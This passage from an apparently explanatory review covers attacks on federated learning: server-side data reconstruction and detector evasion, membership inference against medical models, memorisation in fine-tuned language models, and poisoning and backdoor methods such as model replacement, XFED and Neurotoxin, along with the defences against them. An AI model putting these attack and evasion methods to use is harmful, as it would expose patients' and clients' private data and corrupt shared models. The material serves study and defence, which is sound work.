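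Wang and Li report that SEER singles out exactly one image more than 90% of the time, even in batches of 512. Diana and colleagues describe it as recovering half of the images in such a batch, which doesn't fit a design that extracts one image at a time. The one-half figure may be the share of batches in which the rebuilt image was good enough to count as recovered.

Geminio, a 2025 attack by Shan and colleagues, lets the server describe in words the images it wants to recover, such as "any weapons" or "human faces". The server uses a model that links pictures to text to score how well its own images match the description. It then trains the shared model to make large errors on images that match and small errors on the rest. When a client trains on a mixed batch, the matching images dominate its gradient, and the server can rebuild them by ordinary gradient matching.

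### Getting one client out of a secure sum

A malicious server can bypass secure aggregation by influencing the values that clients submit. In the earlier masking example, clients A, B and C held 3, 5 and 9, which add up to 17. If the server sends A and B models that make their values 0, the sum is 9, which is C's private value. The server learns this value even though the masks cancel correctly and the cryptography works as proven.

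In an attack that Pasquini and colleagues published in 2022, the server sends most clients a model in which certain neurons never switch on, so those neurons' gradients are exactly zero. It sends the victim a model in which they do switch on.

LOKI (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) keeps clients' contributions separate instead of suppressing them. The server sends each client a different set of filters, so that each client's data affect a different part of the gradient. If client A's data affect only the first third of the entries, B's only the second and C's only the last, the three contributions remain separate when the updates are added. The server can then attack many clients in one round, but it must add extra layers to the model, which clients can notice.

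Clients can catch both tricks by checking that everyone received the same model. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025), in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, point out that this check does not work in systems that send clients different models for legitimate reasons, such as personalisation. It also misses attacks that send everyone the same rigged model. For a binning attack, a sum over 100 clients is equivalent to one large batch. Diana and colleagues expect that their attack, given enough rounds, could also recover all the records behind a sum. It would not show which client each record came from, but a record that contains a name could still identify the person.

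### What a client can check

The SEER paper also proposes a way to detect other attacks. The client compares the largest gradient in its batch with the sum of all the others. If the gradients have sizes 9, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the server has singled out one example. But when Wang and Li ran the binning attack on an image network, the ratio stayed close to 0, far below the alarm level of 1. Binning makes the images separable by subtraction without making any one of them dominate.

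Carletti and colleagues built a broader set of checks and tried them on four attacks whose designers had presented them as stealthy: Shi's version of binning, SEER, Geminio and the *paired weights* attack. In the last of these, by Wang and colleagues (2024), each neuron's weights are a negative multiple of its neighbour's, so at most one of the pair can switch on. The client checks three things:

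1. **The weights.** Before training, the client looks for neurons that are nearly identical or multiples of each other, weights that take too few different values, and biases that are sorted or evenly spaced. Any one of these raises the alarm.
2. **The errors.** The client keeps its own model from the last round it joined, and compares each example's error under the old and new models. It looks for a jump in the largest error, many new outliers, a rise in the top 5% of errors and a more uneven spread. Two of these four signs raise the alarm.
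3. **The gradients.** SEER makes gradients unusually small and uniform. The client again compares the two models and raises the alarm on two of three signs.

The checks caught every attack in all 22 settings, each repeated ten times. False alarms stayed below 1% in 19 of the settings. The other three, all with ten clients, had rates of 7.3%, 24.3% and 33.9%. More conservative thresholds reduced the two highest to 3.7% and 4.1%, and detection stayed near 100%.

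Comparing models could mislead a client that has missed several rounds, because an honest model also changes in that time. Carletti and colleagues therefore ran SEER and Geminio with only 30% of clients taking part in each round. An attack round still looked more suspicious than an honest one at least 98.9% of the time. On a data-centre graphics card, the slowest check took 10 to 19 seconds per round, and a phone would need much longer.

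Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. At 4.1%, a client would refuse about eight out of 200 honest rounds, and a single real attack would be hard to distinguish from those false alarms. Under the published procedure, the client also stops training and notifies the server, which in this case is the attacker.

The more serious gap is that none of the attacks was designed with these checks in mind. Some of the checks look easy to get round. The server could shuffle the neurons so that their biases are no longer in order, which doesn't affect the subtraction. It could also multiply each neuron's weights and bias by a different positive number, which makes the neurons look different without changing their thresholds, and add a little noise so that they aren't exact multiples of each other. The outgoing weights would be harder to disguise, because noise there would leave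 traces of other images after the subtraction. For SEER and Geminio, the server could penalise suspicious errors and gradients while it trains the rigged model. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that future attackers would have to imitate honest training, but nobody has shown how much data such an attacker could still recover.

Wang and Li propose a simpler check, which takes less than a second on a consumer graphics card. The client runs five practice steps on 128 of its own examples and records the average, spread and largest value of the weights in the layers that attackers usually target. It then scores each new value by how many standard deviations it lies from the earlier ones. Scores for an unrigged model stayed below 4,000, while some reached almost 100 billion under an attack that rigs the final layer to magnify one example.

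That gap is very large, but it comes from a single, crude attack. Wang and Li say their detector can defend against every known attack of this kind, but they report no detection or false-alarm rates and no results for SEER, the attack they consider hardest to spot.

### Is a malicious server realistic?

Du and colleagues rank model tampering as the hardest of their assumptions for a real server to satisfy. Wang and Li conclude that such attacks "do not constitute a serious threat" in practice, because an attack strong enough to recover much data either leaves visible traces or needs unusual conditions.

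Wang and Li's best argument is that SEER relies on batch normalisation, which links the images in a batch and so lets the model respond to the darkest one, whatever its brightness. Without that link, the server has to fix a brightness range in advance. If the range matches one image in 512 on average, a batch of 512 has only a 37% chance of containing exactly one match. Many newer networks have dropped batch normalisation. Wang and Li also argue that several local training steps would overwrite the rigged weights.

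Both points are plausible, but Wang and Li report no experiment in which they removed batch normalisation or added local steps. Diana and colleagues suggest that the server could prevent the overwriting by setting an extremely low learning rate, so that the weights barely change during local training, but they haven't tested this either.

Clients would also have to run the checks, but Diana and colleagues assume that clients load whatever they receive. In a typical phone system, a dishonest operator could leave the checks out of the training program it supplies. A hospital with its own software and technical staff is better placed to inspect a model, but it is also a more attractive target. One rigged model that gets through may be enough for an attack to succeed, even if the server behaves honestly in every other round.

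### Remedies

Cryptographic proofs like those of Lesaignoux and colleagues could show that each new model is the average of the last round's updates, which would prevent the server from sending rigged weights after the first round. Suimon and colleagues consider such proofs too computationally demanding. Some deployed systems instead let clients verify the code that the server runs.

Suimon and colleagues change secure aggregation itself. Their protocol, *per-element secure aggregation*, reveals an entry of the sum only if enough clients contributed a non-zero value to it. Suppose the minimum is two clients and the updates are (4, 0, 1), (3, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 2). Ordinary secure aggregation reveals (7, 5, 3), which exposes the third client's 5. The new protocol reveals the 7 and the 3 but hides the 5.

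Each client adds an extra mask to its non-zero entries and tells the server which entries they are. A small random group of other users, the *decryptors*, can compute these masks. They count the contributors to each entry and release the combined mask only if the count reaches a minimum. If the server claims contributors that don't exist, the decryptors return masks that nobody added, and the entry stays scrambled. Colluding clients could inflate the count, so the minimum has to rise with the number of colluding clients. If ten clients might collude, the decryptors must require 12 contributors to guarantee that at least two are honest.

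This stops the attack that silences everyone except the victim, but it leaves several gaps:

- Any non-zero number counts as a contribution. A server that made the other clients' entries tiny instead of zero might still meet the minimum.
- Binning can survive it. If eleven clients hold one image each, all brighter than 0.2 and ten of them brighter than 0.4, both neurons pass a minimum of ten. Their difference is still the eleventh client's image.
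- The server learns which entries each client changed. In a model's word table, those entries reveal the words a client used, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Suimon and colleagues protect only selected linear layers, so this applies only if someone extends the method to word tables.

Diana and colleagues know of no robust defence against their attack except noise added by the client. Wang and Li write that SEER can get past differential privacy, which is consistent with the guarantee when $\varepsilon$ is large.

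In federated tuning of language models, clients usually train only an *adapter*, a small add-on to a large model that stays fixed. *TriShield* (Wei, 2026) describes an attack called NeuroImprint, which rigs the adapter so that each training text updates its own "memory" neuron exactly once. The server can then divide that neuron's weight change by its bias change to recover the text. The attack reportedly recovers 59% to 79% of the training data across four families of language models.

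Wei proposes three defences for the client. The client resets adapter neurons that look artificial. It runs a few practice steps on public text to fill the optimiser's running averages, so that a later update no longer reflects a single gradient. It also keeps only the part of its update that points in directions public text also produces. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the server recovered no private words from clients with 8 to 1,024 texts. It also recovered none using five variants of the attack, though one of these didn't work even without a defence.

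The evidence for Wei's claim of "zero utility loss" is weak. In the accuracy test on GPT-2, the model got eight of 15 examples right without the defence and seven with it. The large-scale accuracy figures with the defence are projections, not measurements. The last step discards about 88% of the update, which may include what the model could learn from the private texts but not from public text. The privacy proof for that step also assumes that the memory neurons' gradients point away from the directions the client keeps. An attacker who knows about the defence has good reason to break this assumption, and when Wei kept more directions, one variant of the attack succeeded at half of the memory neurons.

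## Experiments on what the trained model reveals about the people in its data

The attacks on training data described so far use what the server and clients exchange during training. An attacker can also learn from the finished model whose data it was trained on, even if they can only send it inputs and read its predictions.

### Testing whether a record was in the data

Membership inference relies on models usually being slightly more confident about their training records than about new ones. High confidence alone proves little, because any good model will be confident about an easy record. The attacker therefore has to find out how confident a model would be about this record with and without having trained on it:

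1. Collect data similar to the target model's training data.
2. Train a set of comparison models, half of them with the record and half without it.
3. Note how much confidence each comparison model gives to the correct answer for the record.
4. Query the target model with the record and see which half its answer resembles.

Confidence values bunch up near 100%, so attackers usually convert a confidence $p$ to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which spreads them out. Suppose models trained with a certain scan average 4 on this scale (98% confidence), models trained without it average 1 (73%), and both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model returns 97% confidence (3.5 on this scale), a model trained with the scan is about 20 times as likely to give that value as one trained without it.

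*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) credits Shokri and colleagues (2017) with introducing comparison models. It also reports that work from 2022 found that the original version of the attack substantially underestimates how much a model leaks.

### How an average hides the people at risk

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 records, half of which were in the training data. The attack identifies 50 members with certainty and guesses at random for the other 9,950. On average, it gets 50 + 9,950/2 = 5,025 answers right, an accuracy of 50.25%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing alone, even though the attack has revealed that 50 people's records were in the training data.

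Researchers therefore often report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Here the attack can identify 1% of the members with no false positives, while random guessing at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would identify only 0.01% of them.

False positives also matter because most people are not in any given dataset. Suppose an attacker tests a million people, of whom 1,000 are members. A false-positive rate of 1% wrongly flags about 10,000 people, so even if the attack finds every member, fewer than one in ten of the people it flags is a member. At a rate of 0.01%, it wrongly flags about 100.

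But the true-positive rate is still an average over people. If there are 5,000 members, a rate of 1% could mean that the same 50 people are exposed every time, or that each member has a 1% chance of exposure.

### Measuring the risk to each patient

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) measured each patient's risk separately. The study, led from the Technical University of Munich, covers seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, retinal images, electrocardiograms and emergency department records.

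For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 hadn't. They then computed a score for each record,

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the converted confidence in each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The score is the probability that a model trained on the record gives it higher confidence than a model that wasn't. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means certainty. The scan in the earlier example, with means of 4 and 1, scores 0.98. A patient's score is the highest among their records, because finding one record is enough to reveal the patient's membership.

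Every dataset contained a small group of highly vulnerable patients. The attack was nearly perfect against some individuals even when its overall result was close to guessing. Chance can't explain this, because with 100 models in each group, the standard error for a record with a true score of 0.5 is only about 0.04.

More powerful models put more patients at risk. These are the results for the skin photographs, where Knolle and colleagues had no patient identifiers and treated each image as a separate patient:

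| Model | Image size in pixels | Patients with a score of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (WRN-28-2) | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network (WRN-40-4) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

Knolle and colleagues attribute the increase to model capacity. However, the largest increase, between the last two rows, came with larger images and no change in architecture. Diagnostic performance also improved greatly, which makes the risk harder to avoid. The paper cites a theory that a model needs to memorise unusual records to do well on rare cases.

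Under-represented groups often made up a disproportionate share of the most vulnerable 1% of records. In the emergency data, records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this 1% 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Records from Black patients appeared 31% more often, and those from cancer patients 18% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the models had learned only to predict breast density. Group size explains part of the pattern, but its correlation with risk was only weak to moderate.

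These scores are for an attacker who has the patient's record and can train many models on similar data. Some patients remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

Knolle and colleagues also tried an attack that needs much less computation on two public X-ray models, using one existing model for comparison. Its overall scores were 0.61 and 0.65. Members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have been telling the hospitals apart.

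### What federated training adds

Knolle and colleagues point out that federated training offers no protection against attacks on the finished model. It also gives insiders more ways to attack, because they see a series of models and can influence the next one.

Nasr and colleagues (2019) showed that a participant could infer membership just by observing the shared model from round to round, according to *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026). *United We Defend* (2026) describes two newer attacks that use this history. FTA tracks how quickly the model's confidence or error on a record changes over the rounds, and needs no comparison models. FedMIA requires an attacker who can see individual updates, and assumes that only the target client could hold the record. It can therefore use the other clients' updates, instead of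 separate comparison models, to estimate what training without the record looks like.

A client can also attack actively. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* lists a method based on *gradient ascent*, in which the attacker sends an update that increases the model's error on the target record. Suppose this raises the error from 0.2 to 0.5. If the error falls back to 0.25 in the next round, another client has probably trained on the record, but if it stays near 0.5, probably no other client has.

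A passive client sends nothing unusual for the server to detect. Active attackers do send unusual updates, but according to *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing*, they can keep them within the limits robust aggregation tolerates.

When people's data are spread over several organisations, attackers may also be able to infer that a particular person was in the data. *Res-MIA* (2026) cites work in which attackers did this by combining signals across training rounds, even under certain privacy defences.

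Many of these methods are impractical for large language models. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training a comparison model on text took over 50 times as much graphics memory as training one on small images. They also found that fine-tuning was nearly complete after one pass through the data, which leaves little training history to analyse.

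The ProjRes attack needs only one round and no comparison models. An honest-but-curious server runs the target text through the model, takes the vector that reaches a trainable layer, and measures how far it lies from the space spanned by the client's gradient. A small distance suggests that the client trained on the text. TIGER uses the same kind of distance to recover words.

Deng and colleagues report that their attack was nearly 100% accurate in most tests on four language models. The server must see each client's one-step gradient separately, so secure aggregation would remove the attack's main input. They also describe the attack as effective under strong differential privacy, but if the noise gave each update an $\varepsilon$ of 1, no attack could exceed about 73% accuracy on an even mix of members and non-members. Near-perfect results are therefore possible only with weaker protection.

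The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports that defences based on *distillation*, in which a second model learns from the first one's outputs, typically cut attack accuracy to 50–55% with little loss of model accuracy. Such low attack accuracy is weak evidence of safety, since the attack with 50.25% accuracy still exposed 50 people.

### Inferring facts about a client's whole dataset

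In property inference, the attacker trains one group of models on data with some property and another on data without it, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Melis and colleagues (2019) showed that participants in collaborative training could recover attributes unrelated to the model's task.

Attacks commonly target the mix of labels in a client's data, such as the share of a clinic's patients who have a certain disease. The last layer's gradient, which reveals the label of a single image, also reveals the mix in a batch. With the usual error function, the gradient for a class's bias is the average probability the model gives that class minus the class's share of the batch. If the model gives pneumonia an average probability of 0.5 and the gradient is −0.3, then 80% of the batch has pneumonia.

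The server doesn't know the exact average probability, because it depends on the client's data. *Fed-Listing* (2026) therefore simulates federated training on similar data with many different label mixes, then trains an attack model to infer the mix from the last layer's gradients over all rounds. With randomly assigned labels, more simulations improved the attack.

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, argues that property inference rarely threatens individuals, since it reveals facts about a whole dataset. He makes an exception for federated learning, because if a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, a property of the dataset is also a fact about the owner. For a hospital, the same attack might reveal a commercial secret, such as how many patients it treats for a certain condition. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*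 lists a version of property inference that works on the shared model, so secure aggregation doesn't stop it.

### Training text that language models repeat

A language model can leak whole passages of its training text. Researchers usually test for this *memorisation* by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest.

In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) simulated three institutions that fine-tune a shared model on medical questions. They mixed in real clinical notes on 296 patients and repeated 30% of the notes ten times. After five rounds, they prompted the model with 10 to 500 tokens from a note and counted a leak if it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

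Full fine-tuning still caused what the researchers call alarmingly high memorisation. Repeated notes and longer prompts both increased it greatly. An attacker who already has 500 tokens of a patient's note has less left to learn, so the results for long prompts overstate the practical danger.

They compared this with *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a common type of adapter. The correction it adds to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$, whose shared inner dimension is the *rank*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 reduces the number of trainable values from 16.8 million to about 131,000. In the federated tests, LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

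The rank matters a great deal. Bossy and colleagues measured its effect in ordinary centralised training of Llama 3.2 3B, a model with three billion parameters:

| LoRA rank | Notes seen once, reproduced exactly | Notes repeated ten times, reproduced exactly | Accuracy on medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% |
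| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

Removing duplicates would have helped more than any choice of rank above 16. The most accurate model also memorised almost half of the repeated notes, so in this test keeping memorisation low meant losing about three percentage points of accuracy.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) also found that LoRA reduces memorisation, in centralised tests on the much smaller GPT-2. It reports that model size and duplication don't have their usual effect under LoRA. Bossy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is too small to show those effects.

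It is less clear whether federation itself helps. Bossy and colleagues found less memorisation than in centralised training for most models, but slightly more for Llama 2 7B. Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear difference. They also trained on three clients, but used a plagiarism detector that counts paraphrases and similar ideas as well as exact copies. It checked the model's output against the training texts of every client:

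| Task | Centralised: prompts that triggered a match | Federated: prompts that triggered a match | Federated: match with the same client's text | Federated: match with another client's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.56% | 0.43% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Dialogue | 3.42% | 3.99% | 1.53% | 1.45% |
| Question answering | 2.15% | 2.92% | 1.45% | 0.81% |
| Classification | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

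The last two columns are averages over clients or pairs of clients, so they don't add up to the federated total. The classification results are zero partly because the answers were shorter than the detector's minimum length.

A match with another client's text matters most, because it means one participant could extract another's data using its own prompts. But the nearly equal rates for dialogue may also mean that the model produces stock phrases found in all three datasets. That would help explain why short prompts, which allow many common continuations, produced more matches in this study, while long prompts, which point to a particular note, produced more leaks in Bossy's.

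The training algorithm also affected the rate of same-client matches. In question answering, the rate rose from 1.45% to 3.68% under FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages clients from drifting far from the shared model.

Neither study shows what happens with thousands of clients. Bossy and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which federated training greatly reduced memorisation, but its model had only 1.3 million parameters. Their own results suggest that a small consortium shouldn't rely on federation to prevent memorisation.

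### What private training costs and how much it helps

Differentially private training limits each record's influence, so it should help the most exposed patients as well as the average one. Knolle and colleagues tested this on electrocardiograms and mammograms. The attack's success against individual patients fell as $\varepsilon$ decreased. But at $\varepsilon = 1$, some patients still had scores above the theoretical limit for a single record, because the guarantee covered each record separately and many patients had contributed several. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a guarantee for each patient.

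Estimates of how much privacy protection reduces accuracy vary widely. Domingo-Ferrer writes that useful levels of privacy can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more, but doesn't measure this. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy very little, and say more tuning would probably have made their own private models more accurate. For federated fine-tuning with LoRA, Bossy and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found noticeable losses even with a large $\varepsilon$. Since noise reduces accuracy more in small groups, a result from a large public image collection may not apply to five hospitals.

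Ordinary measures against overfitting may be enough to protect typical records. Domingo-Ferrer describes a study in which they gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than differential privacy. In an earlier study, only differential privacy stopped a model from memorising random sequences planted in its data. He considers the planted sequences a pessimistic test, because they are outliers and therefore easy to detect. Given Knolle's results, their being outliers seems a good reason to use them, since patients with unusual records are often at greatest risk.

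Bossy and colleagues also found that clipping gradients without adding noise reduced memorisation and improved accuracy, though clipping alone gives no formal privacy guarantee. Adding noise to the weights after training didn't improve the balance between memorisation and accuracy.

In its announcement of the *Nature* study, the Technical University of Munich (2026) reports that the researchers also want developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model and to strictly control access to it.

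### When membership matters

According to Knolle and colleagues, learning that someone's X-ray helped train a model for a general population may be harmless, but learning that their data helped train a model that predicts how well cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy reveals their diagnosis.

Domingo-Ferrer argues that such cases are rare. Suppose Alice knows her neighbour Neil's age, job and postcode, and finds that a matching record was in the data. Unless the dataset covers the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, so Neil can deny that it is his. If the dataset covers everyone, Alice already knows that Neil is in it, and she can learn something new only if all the matching records share the same sensitive value, such as a diagnosis.

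This argument works well against an attacker who knows only a few common facts. It is much weaker when the attacker has Neil's scan, because no one else is likely to have an identical one. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes a more useful test, which is whether the information needed to detect membership identifies one person.

Alice could also use membership inference to find a missing detail, such as Neil's diagnosis. She would test his record once with each possible diagnosis and see which version looks like a member. With ten possible diagnoses, this takes ten tests. Reconstructing a whole record this way quickly becomes impractical, because 64 unknown bits would require up to $2^{64}$ tests, or about 18 billion billion.

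Memorisation might harm patients even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), a follow-up to the *Nature* study, found that training on a patient's old records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's later records, including some made after the patient's health had changed. The paper warns that people who contribute data could later be misdiagnosed because the model recognises features of the patient rather than of the disease.

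## Experiments on poisoning and backdoors

A model that memorises its training data will also learn what a dishonest client teaches it. In *data poisoning*, the client runs the prescribed training program but feeds it false examples, such as pictures of cats labelled as dogs. In *model poisoning*, the client makes up the update and so controls every number in it.

Attackers also have different goals. An *untargeted* attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor does not show up in ordinary accuracy tests.

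Attackers benefit most from controlling their updates directly when there are many honest clients. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) attacked a word predictor trained by 80,000 participants. Eight dishonest participants who wrote their own updates made the backdoor work half the time, while attackers who could only falsify their data needed 400 participants to achieve the same result.

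### Small shifts that robust rules accept

In the simplest untargeted attacks, a malicious client sends random noise or an honest update with its signs reversed. Robust rules such as the trimmed mean discard extreme values, so attackers began to send values that an honest client might have sent.

Suppose eight honest clients propose changing a weight by 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 1.8, which average 1. Two attackers submit values meant to pull the result down. The server drops the two lowest and two highest of the ten values and averages the other six.

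| Each attacker sends | Values left after trimming | Trimmed mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| −100 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.77 | −19.20 |

Sending 0.2 damages the trimmed mean exactly as much as sending −100, and the value looks normal because one of the honest clients also sent 0.2. The trimmed mean does slightly worse than the plain average against this attack.

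A trimmed mean of 0.77 instead of 1 only slows training down. Late in training, however, honest changes scatter around zero. If we subtract 1 from every value, including the attackers' 0.2, the honest average is 0 and the trimmed mean is −0.23. The attackers then decide which way the weight moves, and they can do this for every weight in every round.

*A Little Is Enough*, an attack from 2019, calculates how far the attackers can go. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, explain the method. For each weight, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest values, and all send $\mu - z\sigma$ (or $\mu + z\sigma$). With $n$ clients, $f$ of them dishonest, they choose the largest $z$ for which

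$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With 100 clients and 20 attackers, the right-hand side is 49/80 and $z$ is about 0.29. About 31 of the 80 honest clients should then lie even further out on the same side. Together with the 20 attackers they make up 51 of the 100 values, which is enough to drag the median out to the attackers' value.

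Later attacks search for the largest shift that will pass:

- **Fang (2020)** works out which way each weight is moving and pushes it the other way. In the version aimed at Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, the attackers look for a push that Krum will still select. If they can't find one, they add near-copies of their update to give it close neighbours.
- **Min-Max (2021)** doesn't need to know the server's rule. It shifts the average honest update as far as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest ones. In the example above, it would allow 0.2, which is 1.6 away from the furthest honest value, just as 0.2 and 1.8 are from each other.

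These attacks generally assume that the dishonest clients share information, and some assume that they can see honest updates too. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, drop both assumptions. Each attacker computes its own honest update $\phi$ and submits

$$\phi - \mu\,\frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert},$$

which pushes it backwards by a distance $\mu$. (This $\mu$ is a distance, not the mean above.) The attacker estimates a safe distance from the shared model's recent changes, which every client can see. If one weight recently changed by 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, the median is 1.0 and the typical deviation from it is 0.1. XFED adds four times that deviation to the median and gets 1.4. An attacker whose honest change is 1.1 therefore sends −0.3.

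A value of −0.3 would stand out in one dimension, but honest updates to a model with many weights already lie far apart. Mouri and colleagues argue that, after enough rounds, two honest updates are about as far apart as the shared model moves in a round.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studied an attack by a single malicious client, so XFED's claim to be the first study of model poisoning without collusion is too broad. XFED adds an untargeted attack by many independent clients against robust aggregation rules.

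### Replacing the model in one round

To plant a backdoor, Bagdasaryan and colleagues scaled up the attacker's update so that it survives averaging. Let $G$ be the current shared model and $X$ a backdoored version that the attacker has trained. The server computes

$$G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (L_i - G),$$

where $L_i$ is client $i$'s model, $n$ is the number of participants and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. The attacker submits $G + \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G)$. The factor $n/\eta$ cancels, so the new model is $X$ plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this *model replacement*.

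For example, suppose the server takes a plain average of the changes from ten clients. One model weight is 4.0, and an attacker who wants it to be 4.3 reports a change of 3.0 instead of 0.3. If the other nine changes add up to 0.2, the average change is 0.32 and the weight becomes 4.32. The method works best when training has nearly converged and the honest changes are small.

The scaled update is large enough to stand out. If the server clips changes to 0.5, the attacker can contribute only 0.05 per round and needs at least six rounds to move the weight by 0.3. To get past other checks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues changed the attacker's training objective to penalise updates that look unusual, for example because they point in a different direction from the shared model. Secure aggregation helps the attacker by hiding its update. Krum also helps if it selects that update, because no other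 updates then dilute the backdoor.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests on image classification and word prediction, a single attacker selected for a single round could bring the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. They report that the backdoor then lasted for many rounds, and that an attacker controlling fewer than 1% of participants could stop the model from unlearning it. Bhagoji's attack, by contrast, has to continue in every round, they say, because its high learning rate on the backdoor examples makes the backdoor fade sooner. They recommend a low learning rate.

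Training on honest clients' data removes a backdoor only if those data include correctly labelled examples of the inputs it targets. If an attacker trains the model to classify ordinary cars as birds, thousands of correctly labelled car images will correct the error. But few honest clients have images of cars with a racing stripe, so a backdoor that affects only those cars is more likely to persist, and it hardly changes the overall accuracy.

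*Edge-case* attacks go further by using rare inputs, such as old handwritten digits that differ in style from the modern ones in the training set. *Neurotoxin* applies the same idea to the weights. A small share of the entries usually accounts for most of the honest clients' combined gradient, so the attacker changes only the weights that those clients hardly update.

### Comparing updates with a trusted one

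Robust rules judge updates by how they compare with each other, which becomes difficult when attackers imitate honest clients. FLTrust, a defence from 2021, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, called the *root dataset*. In each round, the server trains on it to get a reference update $g_0$, and gives every client's update $g_i$ a trust score

$$S_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $g_i$ and $g_0$. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and takes an average weighted by trust.

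With a reference of (3, 4), for instance, an update of (300, 400) gets a trust score of 1 but is scaled down to (3, 4), which stops an attacker from overwhelming the average with a huge update. An update of (4, 3) gets a score of 0.96. The reversed update (−3, −4) gets zero, so it has no effect on the average.

FLTrust depends on representative root data. Mouri and colleagues tested it on Purchase, a set of shopping records with 100 classes, using 100 root examples. With balanced root data, the model reached 73.9% accuracy without an attack, and XFED lowered this by 8.8 points. When 90% of the root examples came from one class, accuracy without an attack fell to 60.2%, and XFED lowered it by another 17.1 points. An honest hospital whose patients don't resemble the root data could also get a low trust score.

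Clustering defences need no trusted data. FLAME (2022) groups updates that point in similar directions and keeps the main group. It then clips those updates to the median length and adds noise to remove what remains of any backdoor. SignGuard instead groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries.

These defences rely on honest clients forming the largest dense group. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can fail. When clients' data differ, honest updates scatter, while coordinated attackers can form a tight cluster that looks more trustworthy. Older methods that always split updates into two groups also discard honest clients in rounds when nobody attacks.

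EnCAgg is meant for attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others, so that their share keeps changing. It works in four steps:

1. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the updates vary most.
2. It clusters these points, using the distance between two clients it knows to be honest to decide how close neighbours should be.
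3. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster. These form bridges to honest updates that the clustering had left isolated.
4. The server clusters everything again and averages only the real updates in the honest cluster.

The researchers report better results than earlier defences on two image datasets and one news recommendation dataset. But the server must know of at least two clients that are certainly honest, and an attacker who compromises one of them corrupts the reference. The method also relies on attackers differing from honest clients more than honest clients differ from each other. If honest clients differ more from each other, the two directions will mostly show honest variation, and a bridge might reach an attacker as easily as an unusual hospital.

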